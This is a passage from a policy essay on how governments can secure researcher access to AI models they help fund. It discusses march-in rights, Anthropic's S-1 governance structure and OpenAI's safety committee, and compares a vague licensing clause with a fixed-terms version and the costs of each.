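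Conditions on the use of data can burden academics as well as companies. If the Protein Data Bank had demanded payment or low prices from everyone who trained a model on its structures, the academics who built the open Boltz-2 model would have faced the same demands as Google DeepMind. Charging only above a certain level of sales would avoid most of this problem.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act and give the government no licence or march-in rights unless the agency negotiates for them. Woodson writes in Issues in Science and Technology that Congress first let NASA use these agreements in 1958 and that some agencies now use them increasingly often. The National Science Foundation is testing them in a programme called X-Labs. In June 2025 the Defense Department used an other transaction agreement to award OpenAI a prototype project worth up to $200 million.

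Officials can use this freedom to ask for a price limit or a share of revenue, but they can also forget to ask for anything. Congress could make that less likely by requiring agencies to explain in writing why a large agreement has no government licence or research access, as they already must when they depart from the Bayh-Dole Act's usual terms.

The government has more bargaining power in some public AI programmes than in others. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate much of the computing for the National AI Research Resource pilot, so the government depends on their goodwill. It has more bargaining power in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to train AI on federal scientific data. The Energy Department runs the programme and signed agreements with 24 organisations in its first month, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The president's order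 calls for policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. The department could add access terms to these policies with little risk of driving companies away, because they can't get the same data and laboratories elsewhere.

A government that buys shares can also make its rights depend on a particular event. As part of its August 2025 deal with Intel, the US government received the right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share. It can use that right only if Intel's stake in its contract chip-making business falls below 51 percent, which can be established without judging whether Intel has behaved reasonably.

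### Who controls Anthropic

Access terms bind a company only on the points they cover, and on everything else the public depends on whoever runs the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the unusual structure the company built to address this.

The board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of that vote. Members of the public who buy shares split the remaining 49.9 percent, no matter how many shares they own.

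If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve three-year terms and only about a third of the board will come up for election at a time, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Any new majority of shareholders will therefore take longer to change the board.

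The trustees are the closest thing the public has to a representative, but the public does not choose them. They appoint their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit, according to Zinner. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and specialists in global health, national security and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

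The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, which Frazier said could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

The trust could also lose its majority on the board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat among its four and let employees vote on it. The committee has the same power if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. In a serious dispute, the trust could be sure of only three seats, the founders would normally decide another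 three, and employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's account of the company's filing in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it would probably have to do so through its directors. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger loops. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had found no explicit rule on who decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

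Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of its stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026. The shares carry no general votes, so the fund adds money for public purposes without giving the public more influence over the company.

### Who could step in, and would they?

OpenAI's nonprofit has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, because its safety committee can halt a release itself. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group first assesses each model's risks, and then Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can halt a release only if it learns of a problem in time. Since September 2026, the nonprofit's directors have included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends meetings of the company's board but can't vote there. That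 gives the nonprofit another director who can watch the company without sharing responsibility for its profits.

Governments have occasionally acted much faster than they have with march-in rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the president received a "golden share" with a veto over listed decisions, such as moving production abroad or closing plants before agreed dates. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers it would stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use the share, and the company reversed its decision that month.

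In that case the decision was public and affected voters who knew whom to blame. Few voters would notice if a model became too expensive for university researchers, so a similar power over AI might go unused. The table compares the existing powers.

| Power | Who can use it? | On what evidence? | How quickly? | Do they have reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust replaces directors | A majority of the trustees | Notice of some major actions, and what the directors tell them | Soon, though employees may vote on one seat | They have no money at stake, but do not answer to the public |
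| Anthropic's founders vote their share | A majority of the founders | Detailed inside knowledge | At the next shareholder vote | They care about the mission, but also about their own company |
| OpenAI's safety committee halts a release | A committee of the nonprofit's directors | Mainly the company's own tests | At once | They have a duty to the mission, but some also sit on the company's board |
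| March-in on a federally funded patent | The agency that paid for the research | Petitions and the owner's reply | Years | Little, because refusing costs the agency nothing |
| Golden share in U.S. Steel | The president | Public facts, such as a plant closure | Within weeks | Yes, if voters lose jobs |

Even a legally strong march-in right for AI could have all the weaknesses of the original. Officials might also use it too readily. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If officials had a broad power to take control of models, they could use it against a company in a dispute like that, much as Lutnick used the threat of march-in against Harvard.

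### One licensing clause, drafted twice

Suppose a federal agency lends a company $200 million worth of computing to train a model. In return, the company promises to give university researchers access. A first draft of the agreement might include this clause:

> The company shall make the model available to researchers on reasonable terms. If the agency finds that the company has not done so, the agency may require it to license the model to others.

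The company then triples the price and answers complaints by saying that the new price covers its costs. The agency has to decide whether that is reasonable, and officials who refuse to act will face little criticism. If the agency followed the current march-in regulations, the company would have 30 days to comment informally. The agency could take another 60 days to decide whether to proceed, and the company would then have 30 days to answer the formal notice. These steps could take four months before any hearing, decision or appeal, and the model in the earlier example earned money for only ten months.

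The clause also doesn't specify what a licence would include. A licence might let one university run the model for its own staff, or give every competitor the weights.

A second draft could replace these judgments with fixed terms:

1. *Access.* For two years after release, accredited universities may use the company's best commercially available model for research, at the lowest price any business customer pays.
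2. *Breach.* The company breaks this promise if it charges researchers more than that price in any month, or if the service is unavailable to them for more than 5 percent of the month.
3. *Evidence.* An independent auditor checks the company's billing and service records. Any affected university can ask for a check, and the auditor must answer within 10 days.
4. *Repair.* The company then has 30 days to fix the problem and refund any overcharge.
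5. *Licence.* If it does not, one of two cloud companies named in the agreement starts running the model within 10 days, for researchers only. It pays the company a set royalty and may not pass on the weights.
6. *Safety.* The company may suspend access for 30 days if it describes a specific danger in writing. A named safety body decides on any longer suspension.
7. *Appeal.* An arbitrator rules within 30 days, and researchers keep their access in the meantime.

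A university that complained at the end of a bad month would have a working service again within 50 days. The university starts the process, and has a reason to because its researchers have lost access, so no official has to risk a fight with a powerful company. An official who wanted to punish the company for something else could use the clause only if the auditor found a breach.

The licence goes to a host rather than to the public because a company can't take back weights that have spread. The idea of a licensed organisation comes from the proposal for jointly trained models.

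The university record gives several reasons to prefer the second draft. Four decades of argument over "reasonable terms" have not produced a single march-in order, and companies avoided the NIH's pricing clause partly because they could not tell what it required. Precise terms have worked better. Universities routinely use dated milestones, Regeneron accepted an exact limit on its price, and scientists used DuPont's mice much more after the NIH negotiated clear terms for everyone. Nobody has tried the same clause in both forms, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

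AI companies also accept fixed terms from each other. According to Zinner, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and use of AMD's chips reached specified milestones. Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers set out when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The public's protection is much less exact, because Anthropic's directors only have to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving Anthropic "wiggle room".

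### What the fixed terms cost

The earlier $1 billion model brought in $200 million a month for ten months, for a profit of $1 billion. If researchers would have paid $5 million a month more without the second draft's price limit, the fixed terms cost the company $50 million over the life of the model. Investors can subtract that amount before they commit any money.

Under the vague draft, investors might fear an order after three months that let competitors sell the model to everyone. If this cut earnings to $50 million a month for the remaining seven months, the company would earn $1.05 billion less, turning its profit into a $50 million loss. If investors saw a 20 percent chance of such an order, the vague clause would cost them $210 million on average, four times as much as the fixed one.

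But if they thought the chance was below about 5 percent, the vague clause would be cheaper for them. Given the history of march-in, many investors would probably guess that it is, and a company might then prefer the vague wording because it expects nobody to enforce it. Woodson argues that uncertainty about march-in rights already complicates investment in university start-ups. This uncertainty can grow suddenly when a new administration takes office.

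The larger problem with fixed terms is that they cover only what the drafters foresaw. The company could raise prices for all its customers, including researchers, without breaching the terms. It could give researchers a slower service that still counted as available. It could also keep its best model for its own use, as Isomorphic Labs has done with IsoDDE, and the clause would not apply because the model was not commercially available.

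Fixed terms can also take effect when nobody wants them to. If a cyberattack shut the service down for a month, the clause would move the model to another company at a bad time. Each host is also another target for thieves, so the agency would have to pay for good security or accept a smaller choice of hosts.

An agency could recover some flexibility by reviewing the numbers every year and applying any changes only to models that the company has not started to train. Investors would then know the terms for each model before they paid for it. An annual review would not help in an emergency, such as a pandemic in which hospitals needed a model that the company had restricted. In such cases, Congress could extend the law on government use of patents to AI models, with compensation for the company. Officials got cheaper Cipro in 2001 by threatening to use that law. Compensation would limit investors'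 losses, and having to pay it would give the agency some reason to save the power for real emergencies.
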